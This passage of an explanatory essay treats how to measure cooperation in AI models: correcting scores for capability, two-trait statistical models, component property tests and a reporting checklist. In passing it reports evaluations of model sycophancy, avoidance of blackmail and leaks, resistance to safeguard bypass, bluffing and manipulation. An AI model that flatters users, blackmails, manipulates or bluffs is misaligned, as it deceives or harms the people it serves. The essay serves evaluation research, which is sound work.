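Researchers can also leave the games as they are and adjust the score afterwards, starting from its correlation with capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) reported such correlations for other benchmarks. Among chat models, the correlation was 82% for a test of moral knowledge but −67% for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the answer the user prefers. More capable models tended to know more about ethics but were also more sycophantic. About half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability or the amount of computation used in training.

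A researcher can correct a score for capability by fitting a line that predicts the score from capability, then subtracting the predicted score from the actual one. In an invented example, each unit of capability adds 10 points to the score and each unit of disposition adds 5.

| Model | Capability | True disposition | Score | Predicted from capability | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +1 | 35 | 30 | +5 |
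| B | −1 | −2 | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | +1 | +2 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| E | +2 | −1 | 65 | 70 | −5 |

The raw scores put model E second, although it has the second-worst disposition. The remainders put all five models in the right order.

This works because capability and disposition are uncorrelated in the example. Suppose instead that more capable models really are more cooperative, and that the true dispositions of A to E are −1, −3, 0, +3 and +1. The scores are now 25, 25, 50, 75 and 75, and the fitted line rises by 15 points per unit of capability. The remainders are the same as before, so they still rank A above E, even though E is now the more cooperative model. This happens because the regression counts the real link between the two traits as part of the effect of capability. The scores and the capability index are not enough to tell which of the two situations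 is the true one.

The result also depends on which models the researcher includes. Without model E, the first data set gives a steeper line, and the remainders become +7.5 for A, −10 for B, −2.5 for C and +5 for D. Model A now looks more cooperative than D, although neither model has changed.

A larger sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With 25 independent models and no true correlation, the measured correlation will fall between about −0.40 and +0.40 in 95% of samples. With 40 models, the range is about −0.31 to +0.31. Real models also aren't independent, because those from the same developer tend to behave alike. *Safety, or Just Capability?* covers 41 models from only 12 developers. After the researchers adjusted for capability, the developer still explained about a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks and over half in resisting attempts to bypass safeguards.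 With so few models per developer, chance would produce some of this. The rest could reflect disposition or abilities that the capability index missed.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* measured capability with two tests of knowledge, which don't cover planning or strategy. If two models have equal knowledge but one is better at reasoning about partners, that difference stays in the score after the regression and looks like disposition. Noise in the capability index also matters. If it makes up a fifth of the index's variation, the regression removes only about four fifths of the capability effect.

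Newer studies mostly describe the link with capability instead of correcting for it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that some supposed safety benchmarks agreed more with capability tests than with each other. They suggest removing the general capability component as future work. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured tendencies towards harmful behaviour and found them largely unrelated to models' Chatbot Arena ratings. As in the balanced six-game test, though, scores may still need correcting even when their overall correlation with capability is weak.

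Researchers can sometimes remove capability from the measure itself. *Safetywashing* gives the example of the Brier score, which is used to judge whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The score is the sum of a calibration error, which measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and a term that shrinks when a model is very accurate. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the calibration error alone. A cooperation rate can't be split as neatly, because goodwill and planning can lead to the same choice.

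### Estimating both traits at once

A two-trait model estimates disposition and competence together from the pattern of choices across games. The general form comes from item response theory, a family of methods for scoring tests by estimating hidden traits. *Position* (2025), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, gives a version with several traits. For cooperation games it would be

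probability of cooperating in game g = σ(d_g × D + k_g × K − b_g).

D is disposition, K is strategic competence, and d_g and k_g are their loadings in game g. The number b_g is higher in games where cooperation is rarer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researcher decides in advance that d_g is positive in every game, and that k_g is negative in one-shot games and positive in repeated games with an uncertain end.

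Suppose all the loadings are 1 or −1 and b_g is zero. The log-odds of cooperation (the natural logarithm of the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) is then D − K in one-shot games and D + K in repeated ones. The average of the two values is D. Subtracting the one-shot value from the repeated-game value and halving the result gives K.

| One-shot rate | Repeated rate | Estimated disposition | Estimated competence |
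|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 50% | −1.1 | 1.1 |

The first two models have the same estimated disposition, although a test of mostly one-shot games would rank the first well above the second. The method doesn't require equal weights for the two types of game.

But these estimates depend on the loadings, which correlations between games alone can't determine. Additional tests could help. Benchmarks of strategic reasoning that involve no partner's welfare should depend only on K, and dictator games should depend mostly on D. The statistical model still assumes that competence has the same effect whatever the player's goal, which is probably wrong in one-shot games. And when an AI model never cooperates in a game, its log-odds are minus infinity, so the estimate depends on whatever extra assumptions the researcher adds.

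The method also needs many models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared data on five variables from 18 models with random numbers and found no reliable hidden factors.

Research on safety benchmarks suggests that measuring separate traits can be worthwhile. Desai and colleagues tested whether one shared trait or two separate traits better predicted models' answers to pairs of benchmarks. Separate traits helped most when one benchmark rewarded refusing harmful requests and the other rewarded answering harmless ones. But scoring method, such as multiple choice or grading by another model, was a better predictor than subject of which benchmarks agreed. If all the one-shot games in a test used one answer format and all the repeated games used another, a model's reaction to the format could be mistaken for a trait.

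### Measuring the parts of cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes measuring the abilities and tendencies that lead to cooperation instead of cooperation itself. Its author, Cecilia Elena Tilli, warns that a model may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, which could give developers false reassurance. She recommends research on how a given property changes the outcome when agents interact, and on how to measure the extent to which a given agent has that property.

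Her list has five groups of properties, covering motivation, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitments, social norms, and strategy. Several of these properties are relevant to the games discussed so far. Altruism should matter most in one-shot games, while the value an agent places on future rewards matters in repeated ones. An agent's assumptions about partners it doesn't know affect whether it risks cooperating in a stag hunt. Researchers can test each property with many tasks, including some that are harder for a model to recognise as tests than the prisoner's dilemma is.

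*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring a model's tendencies. The method uses easy questions, so that ability doesn't limit the answers, and assumes that a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. In one example, a model that prefers red to blue chooses between a red pot and a blue pot of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A set of such questions shows roughly how strong the preference is.

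The same idea would work for altruism. A researcher could offer a model a series of one-shot choices, each with a different price for giving a stranger $10. A model that pays $1 but refuses to pay $5 values a stranger's dollar at between a tenth and half of its own. Like the dictator game, the task needs very little strategy.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* applies the method to 28 tendencies. It scores competitiveness separately from cooperativeness, because an agent can be high on both, for example in a team sport. Writing questions that measure the intended tendency is difficult. One language model wrote the questions and noted the range of the tendency over which a given answer would be correct, and a second model judged the range independently. The two ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions, and to within one level at both ends on 83.2%. This comparison checks the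 questions but doesn't measure any model's cooperativeness.

The approach would also fail if models had no stable tendencies to measure. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Zaman et al., 2026) tested how often six models manipulated others in six settings, and found that the average correlation between the models' rankings in different settings was only 0.055. If cooperativeness varies as much, a measurement from simple questions will not predict behaviour in a negotiation.

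Tilli acknowledges that strategic competence can also affect the component tests. An agent may break a commitment because it is untrustworthy or because it lost track of what it promised. The list of properties may also leave out something important. She therefore suggests keeping simulated games to check whether agents with certain properties behave as predicted.

### A minimum report

None of these methods works without basic information about the test, which published studies often leave out or get wrong. A report on cooperation scores should include at least the following:

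| Item | What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Games | The payoffs, weight and cooperation rates for each game, with final rounds shown separately | Readers can recalculate the score with other weights |
| Horizon | The exact words that told the model how long the game would last | Hidden and known ends call for different strategies |
| Opponents | Which opponents each model played and how often they cooperated | A model that reciprocates cooperates less with hostile partners |
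| Goal | The full instruction, including whether it told the model to maximise its own points | A model that defects may be following instructions |
| Capability | The correlation with capability for each game, its uncertainty, and the number of models and developers | Opposite effects can cancel in the total |
| Missing answers | The share of empty or unreadable answers from each model and how the program recorded them | A default action can look like a choice |

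A prompt's wording can affect a model's score, as can the goal and horizon it states. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described their bluffing game in more formal language, GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at about 59%. The original prompt included an example of bluffing and the formal one did not, so tone may not be the only cause. Testing at least two wordings would show whether a model's score depends on these details.

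*Safetywashing* recommends that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. For cooperation tests, a correlation for each game is more useful than one for the whole score. Calculating these need not take much work, because Desai and colleagues have published their 53 models' answers and scores on all 56 benchmarks. A team could run its games on some of the same models and use the existing capability scores.
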